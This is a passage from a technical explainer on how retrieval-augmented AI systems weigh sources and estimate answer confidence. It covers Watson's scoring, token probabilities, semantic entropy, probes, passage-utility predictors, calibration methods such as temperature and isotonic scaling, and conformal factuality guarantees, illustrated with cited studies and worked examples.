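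The studies differ in their questions, the product versions they tested and how they define quality. SourceBench gives a page a higher score for being recent and uncluttered, which has little to do with whether its claims are true. So neither ranking is a good general guide to which assistant has the most reliable sources. Vykopal and colleagues found that 86% of GPT-5's rated sources were credible when it used its slower "thinking" mode, and 70% when it did not. GPT-5 selected the mode automatically and used "thinking" in only 58 of 600 conversations, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

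### Can better search make up for poor weighing?

Poor weighing does less harm if unreliable pages never reach the model. Jin and colleagues tested this by pairing two versions of DeepSeek V3.2, one with extended reasoning and one without, with two search tools. Replacing the weaker tool, Tavily, with the stronger one, Gensee, raised the plain model's source score from 70.1 to 76.0 but lowered the reasoning model's from 75.8 to 74.1. They conclude that good search can substitute for reasoning and even outperform it, but the two best combinations were practically tied. The scores also describe the cited pages, not the correctness of the answers. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee.

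A collection of vetted documents offers more control, but it may not contain the answer. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared such a collection with the open web before Iceland's referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. A University of Iceland service used Google's Gemini models to answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 of its own articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs judged that the web version addressed the question 91.5% of the time and the curated version 48.5%. When the curated version fell short, it usually said that its material was insufficient.

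The wider coverage came with worse sources. In 35% of the reviewed web answers (65 of 187), a reviewer flagged at least one source, usually as untrustworthy. Reviewers could flag the service's own articles only for being out of date, so the study does not measure how much more trustworthy those articles were. But among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the curated collection publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web.

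The prompt for web searches included a list of trusted domains, but in a separate test this list raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. Pages outside the list may still be reliable, but the result suggests that a service that needs particular sources has to enforce the restriction in its search software. Minor technical changes can also affect which sources are cited. The live system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in its 287 web answers, while the test system, which used the same model but a different output format, cited it 50 times both with and without the list.

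Better search reduces the need to weigh sources but doesn't remove it, because even a carefully filtered search can return good sources that disagree. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made the best use of outside claims on the sets of questions they already answered well, where search can add the least.

Ordinary software can do the weighing instead. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system that applies Bayes' rule to statements from different sources, each with its own reliability. On questions where reliable and unreliable sources conflicted, it scored 100, against 83 for a capable language model that read all the statements. In another test, the same rule scored 67 when it treated every source as equally reliable, worse than accepting the latest statement (74). So it is easy to move the calculation out of the language model, but the calculation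 still needs a good estimate of r for each source.

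## What signs of confidence does the answering system give?

In 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show "Jeopardy!". A wrong answer on the show costs as much as a right one earns, so before buzzing in, Watson had to estimate the chance that its best answer was correct. Murdock and Tesauro describe its method in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*.

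Watson first collected candidate answers, mostly from a large body of text. Hundreds of algorithms then scored each candidate on different kinds of evidence, such as whether it was the right type of thing (a city, say, if the clue asked for one) and whether dates and places fitted. Watson multiplied each score x by a weight w, added up the results and converted the total into a probability with the logistic function:

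E = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−E))

A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%. If another piece of evidence adds 2, the confidence rises to 88%, and a further 2 brings it to 98%. The team set the weights by logistic regression on about 25,000 old clues with known answers, choosing the weights that made the known results most probable. They also tried decision trees and neural networks, but this simple model consistently worked best.

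Watson answered only if its confidence exceeded a threshold. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering raises the score on average if confidence is above 50%, but a separate program set the threshold to suit the state of the game. The team also tracked accuracy on the 70% of questions where Watson was most confident. Removing the components that checked an answer's type lowered this figure more than it lowered accuracy on all questions, so these components improved Watson's confidence estimates as well as its answers.

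A language model produces no such list of scored evidence, so its confidence has to be estimated from other signals, which depend on what the provider discloses. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 11 need only the model's text and 16 need its probabilities or internal states. Open models provide all three. Some commercial services release a limited number of probabilities, as *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) notes, but many release none.

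### The probability of the answer's words

A language model gives a probability to every token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, which is slightly lower even though none of them was in much doubt. To avoid penalising long answers, researchers usually average over the T tokens:

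perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

The first answer has a perplexity of 1.41 and the second 1.11, where 1 would mean the model gave every token a probability of 100%. Measuring perplexity takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway.

The main weakness of the probability a model gives its answer is that it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". If a model is equally likely to write each of these, none can have a probability above a third, even though all three name the same city. Training a model to follow instructions can also distort its probabilities. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found that perplexity, which is calculated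 from these probabilities, had an average AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.58 for Gemma2-9B.

### Asking the model

Another approach is to ask the model to judge its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and its proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". The probability the model gives to "(A)" is called P(True). Because the reply has a fixed form, the choice of wording no longer affects the probability.

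Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated. It also improved on short-answer questions when the prompt included several of the model's own attempts. For a question about the third president of the United States, the prompt might list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington before the model judged the answer "James Monroe". Including these attempts helped less with long answers such as computer programs. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

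P(True) requires access to token probabilities, and its examples make the prompt long. Asking the model for a confidence between 0 and 100 needs only its text output and takes little extra computation. But the model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such numbers can be right on average without reflecting the model's internal state on a particular question.

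The confidence a model states is often far too high. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions that require combining several facts. It answered 26% correctly, but its stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.64, which suggests typical ratings of around 90%. One explanation, from *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), is that a model asked for a single number can focus on the answer it already prefers.

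A better prompt asks for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1, including one for "none of the above". The model might reply with 0.62 for Paris, 0.18 for London, 0.05 for Berlin and 0.15 for "none of the above". On the same questions, this prompt lowered Qwen3-4B's calibration error to 0.20. Inferring confidence from phrases such as "I am not very sure" worked worse than asking for a number.

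### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question several times can produce different answers. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The share of answers that match the most common one can serve as a confidence score. This method needs only the model's text output, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

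With free text, a program first has to recognise which answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy does this in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose we ask a model ten times for Jacques Offenbach's nationality. Seven answers say in various ways that he was French, two say German and one says Austrian. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

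−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be 0, and if all ten differed, it would be log 10 = 2.30. A score of 0.80 therefore indicates moderate uncertainty. If the three minority answers had all been different, the largest group would still have 70% of the answers, but the entropy would rise to 0.94. This simplified version of the method needs only text. The full version weights the answers by token probabilities, when these are available, but Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform similarly.

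Entropy is not a probability of being correct, so a developer has to use graded answers to convert it into one. It also describes the question as a whole rather than the displayed answer. If the system displayed "German", the entropy would still be 0.80, but only 20% of the samples would agree with that answer. For short answers that a program can match easily, agreement may be more practical. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) prefers agreement because it avoids the extra computation of comparing meanings.

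Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with the models answering from memory. It had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Some errors came from the grouping. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The program treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged the question as uncertain.

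A more serious weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. If it learned a common misconception in training, all ten samples may repeat it, giving an entropy of 0. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch such cases, since a model may repeat an answer while giving its words a low probability. But the probabilities could also be low because there are many ways to phrase the answer.

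### Internal states and separate predictors

The signals so far come from a model's output, but researchers can also look inside an open model. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier, often another logistic regression, trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the answer will be correct. Running a probe takes little compute, but training one requires labelled examples.

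Probes can do poorly on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues' probe had an average AUROC of 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different data set. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained a whole model to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before it had answered. The target for each training question was the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. After training on trivia, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on story completion. Adding story completion and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.85.

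A probe can also detect an error in a model's working without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the early steps of arithmetic problems and had small models continue. In all five model versions, probes distinguished problems with planted errors from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But among the problems with errors, the same probes were close to chance at predicting which final answers would be wrong. The researchers had trained the probes only to detect errors, and every problem in the second test contained one, so probes trained to predict wrong answers might still work. The models' own confidence ratings were no better. They clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the error rates at the two ends were indistinguishable.

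When a model's internal states are unavailable, a separate model can learn to predict its errors from text alone. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) call their version APRICOT in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*. They collected a language model's answers to 12,000 trivia questions and automatically grouped similar questions, such as those about capital cities. If the model answered 75% of a group correctly, each question in the group received a target of 0.75. They then trained a small second model to predict the target from the question and the answer, penalising the squared difference between prediction and target, as the Brier score does.

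This produces moderate, stable ratings, and Ulmer and colleagues report competitive calibration for GPT-3.5 and a small open model. But correct and incorrect answers in the same group have the same target, so the second model learns mainly which kinds of questions are difficult, and may have trouble telling a good answer from a bad one to the same question. It also needs new graded answers whenever the main model changes.

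### Signals that use the supporting text

In retrieval-augmented generation, confidence should depend on the documents as well as the question, and P(IK) provided early evidence that it can. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate P(IK) from questions alone, then asked it which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The model estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly. When they put a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the estimate rose to 78%. Across many trivia questions, short articles raised the estimate more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text.

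Other researchers trained calibrators, separate models that predict whether an answer is correct, directly on the supporting text. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) built one that used information about both the question and the evidence. As Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata point out, work of this kind used reading tests, where every question came with a suitable passage. So the calibrator mainly had to detect when the system had misread the passage. A search engine, by contrast, may return irrelevant or misleading passages.

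Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata designed their passage-utility model for this situation. One of their examples is the question "Who sings Does He Love Me with Reba?" The first retrieved passage describes a duet by Reba McEntire and Linda Davis, and Gemma2-9B answers correctly when given only that passage. The second passage describes the same song under Patti LaBelle's name, and when given that one, the model answers "Patti LaBelle". They collected many such results by giving the model one passage at a time. They then trained a predictor of about 110 million parameters that takes a question and a passage and estimates the passage's usefulness score, which is the average of correctness and support. For a new question, the predictor scores all five retrieved passages, and the highest score becomes the confidence score.

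| Average AUROC on six data sets | Gemma2-9B | Gemma2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Passage utility | 0.79 | 0.78 |

When the larger model answered only the 80% of questions with the highest passage-utility scores, its accuracy rose from 65% to 74%. The passage-utility predictor had the greatest advantage when retrieval was poor, including on questions about things that do not exist. P(True) did about as well as the predictor when the passages contained the answer, and better for three of four models on questions that require combining several facts.

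The comparison somewhat favours passage utility, because the researchers trained a separate predictor for each language model and data set, while semantic entropy needs no training. The predictor also does not use the final answer as input, so the confidence score will still be high if the model draws a wrong answer from a good passage. A grounding checker could catch some of these errors, since it compares the answer with the text.

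Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also found that a model's repeated answers vary less when it has passages to read. If the search for the Reba question returns only the passage about Patti LaBelle, all ten samples may say "Patti LaBelle", giving an agreement of 100% and an entropy of 0. The samples resemble ten websites that copied the same source, so their agreement may be some evidence that the text supports the answer, but it is little evidence that the source is reliable. The researchers suggest that this lower variation is one reason semantic entropy did worse than P(True) in their tests, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had found the opposite for answers from memory. Newer models can also read more examples in a prompt, which helps P(True). Giving each sample a different passage would make the agreement more informative if the passages were independent.

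Combining signals does not always help. In *AB-RAG*, Kamthan (2026) built a system that searches for more passages when its confidence is low. The confidence score combined the model's own certainty (token probabilities or agreement), the match between answer and evidence, and the spread of the search engine's relevance scores. Only the model's certainty strongly predicted correct answers. The match with the evidence was unsuitable for short answers, probably because a one-word answer is not a statement that a text can support. The spread of relevance scores worked in the opposite direction from what Kamthan had assumed. This was a small study by one person on a laptop, but it supports Watson's approach of learning the weights from graded answers instead of choosing them by intuition.

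### How the signals compare on recent models

Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's text. They used four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 mini, and sampled five answers where a method required repetition. These are averages for a selection of methods over three sets of open-ended questions:

| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.23 |
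| Probabilities for several candidates, asked once | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| The same, averaged over five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| DiNCo | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 |

DiNCo lowers an answer's stated confidence if the model also gives high ratings to incompatible alternatives, then combines the result with how well repeated answers agree. SteerConf repeats the same question with prompts that encourage more or less caution, and gives a high score only if the answers and ratings stay stable. Both use more than one kind of evidence, as does averaging stated probabilities over repeated answers. Semantic entropy does not use the model's stated confidence, which may be why it performed worse. Its calibration error also depends on a conversion that Wang and Zhang fitted on just 50 questions.

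Repetition was less useful for GPT-5 mini, the strongest model in the test. Its published results, averaged over the three sets, give an AUROC of 0.82 for asking once for candidate probabilities, 0.81 for the version with five samples and 0.72 for semantic entropy. On questions about a passage, the model was right 96% of the time, and its single stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.01. Averaging over five samples raised the error to 0.11 because a few inconsistent samples pulled the ratings below the model's accuracy. For a model this accurate, one well-designed question about its confidence may be enough.

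Token probabilities can add information where they are available. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models on detecting unsafe content and hallucinations, with a threshold that allowed false alarms in only 1% of cases. Using stated confidence, the models caught 10% of the real cases without extended reasoning and 15.5% with it, and they caught more using token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two by having a model state its confidence as a digit, then averaging the values of all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If "9" has a probability of 60% and "5" has 40%, and the digits stand for 0.95 and 0.55, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79. Before any special training, this method gave an AUROC of 0.84 on one group of questions, but on another its Brier score was 0.31, worse than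 the 0.25 that a constant rating of 50% would get.

Comparisons of token probabilities with stated confidence depend on details that researchers often leave out. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) examined earlier studies and found that some did not specify exactly which words they scored, while others measured the probabilities under a prompt that also asked for a confidence rating. Small differences between the two signals therefore mean little.

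The results are much weaker for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues tested six open reasoning models on medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). They trained most of the confidence estimators on 10,000 questions and tested them on different data sets.

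| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.603 | 0.279 |
| Probe of intermediate answers | 0.598 | 0.197 |
| Token probabilities | 0.639 | 0.178 |
| Network that combines internal states from all steps | 0.659 | 0.154 |
| Separate model that reads the reasoning | 0.672 | 0.160 |
| The same, with information about its structure | 0.670 | 0.148 |

Even the best method ranked a wrong answer above a correct one in about a third of pairs. Agreement among samples could have done better, but the researchers left it out because generating several long chains for every question was too expensive. They also limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model too, and its stated confidence did much better in Wang and Zhang's test, so the difficulty of professional questions probably explains part of the poor result.

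Access to internal states gave no advantage here, since the two methods that read only text had the highest AUROCs. A company that uses a commercial reasoning model could therefore train a separate reader, but only if the provider shows the full reasoning.

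## Why are these ratings hard to calibrate, and how far can they be corrected?

A score can rank answers well and still be wrong as a percentage, as with the support scores from Jev, a grounding checker. With enough graded answers, a developer can correct much of the error, but the correction may stop working when the questions, documents or model change.

### Errors of search and of reading

In retrieval-augmented generation, an answer can be wrong because the search missed the right passage or because the model misread it. A confidence score that accounts only for misreading will be too high. Suppose a search finds a suitable passage for 77% of questions, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time with a suitable passage and 10% of the time without one. About 72% of its answers will then be correct (0.77 × 0.9 + 0.23 × 0.1 ≈ 0.72), but a model that can't distinguish suitable passages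 from unsuitable ones will report about 90% confidence in every answer.

The 77% comes from *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale* by Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022), who studied three systems that combined a search component with a reading component. They tried three ways of correcting the confidence scores, all using temperature scaling, a simple method described below. The first corrected only the reading score, the second corrected the search and reading scores separately, and the third corrected both together, using the correctness of the final answer as the target. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

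| System | Uncorrected | Reading only | Separately | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an answer | 55.1 | 47.3 | 33.5 | 3.8 |
| Copies an answer from a passage | 37.1 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 2.9 |
| Checks a claim | 7.0 | 1.4 | 16.4 | 1.2 |

Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute the poor results in the "reading only" column to the reading component's training, which used only passages that contained the answer. As a result, the component remained confident when a passage didn't contain it. The claim-checking system was affected least, presumably because its search found the right evidence 94% of the time.

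One of their questions was how many episodes there have been of "Corrie", the British soap opera "Coronation Street". The search returned a passage about a series called "Clarkson", and the system answered "ten" with 49% confidence. Temperature scaling lowered this to 22%, but it reduced only the confidence in the reading. The search score stayed at 99%, even though the passage was about the wrong programme.

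### Unfamiliar questions

A rating that is accurate for one kind of question may be far off for another. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model on questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on those and on five other sets, including trivia and news questions. When the model's confidence was 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on the familiar questions and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar ones.

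These two errors can offset each other when the groups are combined. If half of the answers rated 60% came from each group, 62.5% of them would be correct, so the rating would look well calibrated even though it would mislead anyone who asked only one kind of question.

The mixture also makes it harder to decide when to abstain. On an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the model could answer 48% while getting 80% of those answers right. Kamath and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict the model's errors from its five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. They trained it on familiar questions and one unfamiliar set, and tested it with a different unfamiliar set. The share of questions the model could answer at the same accuracy rose to 56%, compared with 75% for a perfect ordering of the same answers.

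The classifier made almost no difference when all the test questions were of one kind. Apparently, the model's own probabilities ranked answers well enough within each kind, but a 60% on one kind could not be reliably compared with a 60% on another. Passage length was one of the most useful clues, partly because it differs between sources and so helps identify the kind of question.

This model is now very old, but current systems have the same problem whenever users ask about something the graded answers did not cover.

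### Unhelpful and contradictory passages

Retrieved passages can also distort the confidence that a language model states. In *NOVA* (January 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model received three passages from Wikipedia and gave an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. The average calibration error was above 0.4 for every model with both search methods tested, and reached 0.58 in the worst case.

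To find out why, they gave two of the models a passage that contained the answer, either alone or with two others that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. Some of the added passages were irrelevant, some were on topic but unhelpful, and some supported a wrong answer.

Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence. It also made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC fell by 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 15.7% for a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Passages on the right topic had a similar effect on confidence. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models became more certain simply because they had more text.

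Contradictory passages harmed calibration the most, increasing calibration error by 31.6% and 35.1% in the two models. A reader who finds that two sources disagree should become less sure, but the models picked an answer and their average confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone.

*When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of overconfidence in systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked entities, instead of ordinary text. It occurs when the retrieved facts are incomplete or unreliable.

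### Ambiguous questions and outdated answers

Some uncertainty comes from ambiguous questions rather than missing information. Suppose 70% of the people who ask about Jacques Offenbach's nationality mean his later French citizenship and 30% mean his German origin. Even with complete information about his life, a system that answers "French" will give only 70% of them the answer they wanted, so a rating of 99% would be too high.

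Ambiguity also makes agreement among repeated answers harder to interpret. If a model answers "French" seven times and "German" twice, the split may come from uncertainty about the facts or from different interpretations of the question. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier trained to recognise ambiguous questions from several generated answers. Its best accuracy was 70.8%, on three sets of questions where earlier methods based on prompts had mostly done no better than guessing. Even an imperfect detector could be useful, because a system that detects possible ambiguity can ask what the user means instead of just lowering its rating.

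Correct answers can also change over time. "Coronation Street" is still running, so its number of episodes keeps rising. A test set with a fixed answer will eventually count the current number as wrong and an old one as right.

A rating can also go out of date. Suppose 95% of a collection of stored answers are correct when someone grades them, and 2% of the remaining correct answers become outdated each month. After ten months, only about 78% (0.95 × 0.98¹⁰) are correct, but a rating fitted at the start will still be 95%. Searching for newer pages helps unless the search returns an old page that fully supports the old answer. In that case, someone has to grade recent answers and fit the rating again.

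### Errors in the grades

Any correction depends on graded answers, and researchers often grade by comparing an answer's wording with the expected wording. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 trivia answers that their system had given confidently but that had been marked wrong. Of these, 62% were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected wording. For another set of questions, the share was 34%. Much of the apparent extreme overconfidence was therefore due to faulty grading.

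The answer key is also why their model seemed underconfident on familiar questions. Each question had one accepted answer in training but several in the test. When the researchers accepted only one answer in the test as well, the model was well calibrated on these questions.

Word matching can also accept unsuitable passages and wrong answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe a common rule that labels a passage as suitable if it contains the expected answer. For the question "Who won the women's worldcup in 2017", with the expected answer "England", this rule accepts a passage about a world cup "to be held in England". They attribute the poor results of correcting search and reading separately to fitting the search score to such faulty labels. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained an accepted answer anywhere in its text. Taken literally, this rule would accept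 "unknown" when the expected answer was "no".

A correction fitted to bad grades will reproduce their errors. Suppose 90% of the answers rated 90% are correct, but the grader rejects one correct answer in ten. Only 81% will then be graded correct, and the correction will lower an accurate 90% rating to 81%. A second test with the same grader would show no calibration error.

### Rescaling a rating

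Rescaling converts a rating into a new one according to how similar ratings turned out in the past. Temperature scaling is the simplest version. A model gives each candidate answer i a raw score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

τ is the temperature. If three candidates have scores of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the leading candidate a probability of 84%, and a temperature of 2 gives it 63%. The developer chooses the temperature that makes the correct answers in a graded set most probable. The leading candidate stays the same, so the system gives the same answers as before with different confidence.

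Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, adds a second adjustable number:

new rating = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ax + b)))

Here x can be a raw score or the logarithm of the old rating's odds. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, a rating of 90% becomes 65% and one of 50% becomes 38%. Temperature scaling with two candidates is the special case where b is 0, so it leaves 50% unchanged.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher old rating never receives a lower new one, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose we have equal numbers of answers rated 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the shares correct are 30%, 50%, 40% and 70%. The middle two shares are in the wrong order, so the method pools them and gives both groups a new rating of 45%. The 60% rating becomes 30%, and the 90% rating becomes 70%. The method's flexibility is useful when there are many graded answers, but with few, it can fit chance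 variation in the data.

Correction can greatly reduce calibration error. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a model how confident it was of answering questions from PopQA, a set that includes many obscure facts. Fitting isotonic regression to graded answers reduced the error from 0.618 to 0.029.

They needed accurate probabilities because their system had to decide whether to answer from memory or search first. Searching costs something, so they multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a discount γ if the system had searched. Searching is worthwhile when

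γ × P(correct after search) ≥ P(correct from memory)

If γ is 0.8 and the system is right 70% of the time after a search, it should search whenever its chance of being right from memory is 56% or less. A model that gives its answer a 90% rating when the true chance is 30% would wrongly skip the search. Rescaling the ratings can correct that decision even if their order stays the same.

But this result covers only answers from memory to one set of questions, PopQA. The isotonic curve relates one model's stated confidence to its accuracy on those questions. If the same model answered easier questions, or read documents first, a stated 90% might correspond to a very different share of correct answers. For answers given after a search, Ding and colleagues used a single probability for all questions, so their method cannot distinguish a good passage from a bad one.

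A low calibration error also doesn't show that the new ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, since rating every answer at the average accuracy would also give a low error. Rescaling adds little or no discrimination because it preserves the order of the ratings, although isotonic regression can create ties that change AUROC slightly. Rating C in the earlier example gave 0.45 to six answers, five of them correct, and 0.1 to four answers, one of them correct. Isotonic regression on these ten answers would change 0.45 to 0.83 and 0.1 to 0.25. Calibration error would fall from 0.29 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.256 to 0.158, but AUROC would stay at 0.79. Rating A, which gave all ten answers their average accuracy of 0.6, would not change.

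Temperature scaling can change the order of answers to different questions, because its effect on an answer's score depends on the scores of the other candidates. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that this reordering brought only modest gains. It lowered the area under the error-coverage curve from 47.4% to 43.7% for the system that copied answers from passages, where a perfect ordering would have reached 26.7%, and from 11.04% to 10.96% for the claim checker. A classifier that took the raw search and reading scores as separate inputs lowered the area for claims to 3.5%. A correction generally needs such extra information about each answer to rank answers better.

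But more elaborate methods can be less stable. This kind of classifier's calibration error on the copied answers grew from 3.0 to 5.1 points when the number of retrieved passages rose from 10 to 50, while temperature scaling's error stayed at about 3.

### Training a model to state better ratings

Developers can also train the language model itself to state better confidence scores. Liu and colleagues began with three rules for an ideal model. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If the passages contradict each other, it should answer from memory and state the confidence it would have had without them. It should do the same if none of the passages helps.

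They had each model write several responses to training questions. For each response, the model assessed every passage, then the passages as a group, and then gave an answer and a confidence score. The researchers discarded responses in which the model misjudged the passages or ignored the rules. From the rest, they kept those whose confidence was closest to 100% if the answer was correct, or closest to 0% if it was wrong. This left about 2,000 examples for training.

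Averaged over the four models, calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.30 and AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73. Training on the same answers and confidence scores without the written assessments left average calibration error at 0.41, so the assessments seem to have mattered. The gains also held for passages from a real search engine.

An average error of 0.30 is still large, though a developer could rescale the trained model's ratings. The rule that the model should fall back on memory when passages contradict each other is also debatable. It makes sense for well-known facts, but a model has no useful memory of a company's private documents or yesterday's news. If one passage comes from a much better source, the model should usually follow that passage.

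### Conformal prediction

A developer can choose an acceptable error rate and look for a rating threshold that achieves it, instead of correcting each rating. Conformal prediction does this with a mathematical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to long answers. The system splits each answer into claims, scores them, deletes every claim that scores below the threshold, and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

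To set the threshold, people first check the claims in a collection of past answers, then find the lowest threshold for each answer at which every remaining claim is true. Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the claims at 0.7 and 0.3 are false. The threshold must be just above 0.7. This also removes the true claim at 0.6, because the method can only remove claims in order of score, lowest first. An answer with no false claims can keep all of its claims.

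With 99 past answers, we get 99 such thresholds. For an error limit of 10%, we sort them from lowest to highest and use the 90th. In general, with n past answers and an error limit of α, we use the threshold in position

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

We can prove this by considering the new answer's lowest safe threshold, which we don't know, alongside those of the 99 past answers. If the new answer is exchangeable with the past ones, meaning that every order of the 100 answers is equally probable, then its threshold is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case it is no higher than the threshold we chose, so every claim we keep is true.

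The argument does not depend on how good the scores are. Random scores would also meet the error limit, but the system would have to delete many more true claims. However, an error limit of 1% requires at least 99 past answers. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and the system can only guarantee the limit by deleting every claim.

The limit applies to whole answers, so at most 10% of answers should contain a false claim, however many claims each answer makes. A claim counts as true if the people who checked the past answers accepted it. Mohri and Hashimoto, for example, also accepted subjective statements.

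They labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three sets, and scored each claim by how often it reappeared in five other answers to the same prompt. On average, the results closely matched the chosen error limits. In biographies, where GPT-4 made many errors, the share of answers with no false claims rose from less than a third to about 80%, and the system kept around half the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, this share rose by about 15 percentage points after the system deleted a quarter of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the system kept the claims about his career and deleted his date of birth and a claim about award nominations.

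### The guarantee is an average

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of past answers a developer might collect and over new questions. With 99 past answers and a 10% limit, the actual share of error-free answers has a standard deviation of about 3 points from one set to another. The standard deviation was about 9 points in Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, which used only 25 past answers at a time and tested on the other 25.

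It also averages over easy and difficult questions. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, had Gemma 3 12B write 300 texts on each of eight topics. They aimed for 80% of the filtered texts to have no false claims. One threshold for all topics achieved this on average, but the share ranged across topics from 65% (artworks) to 88%. Someone who asked only about artworks would have received false claims in 35% of answers rather than the intended 20%.

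| Topic | One threshold | Adjusted to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% |
| Biographies | 75.4% | 79.8% |
| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% |
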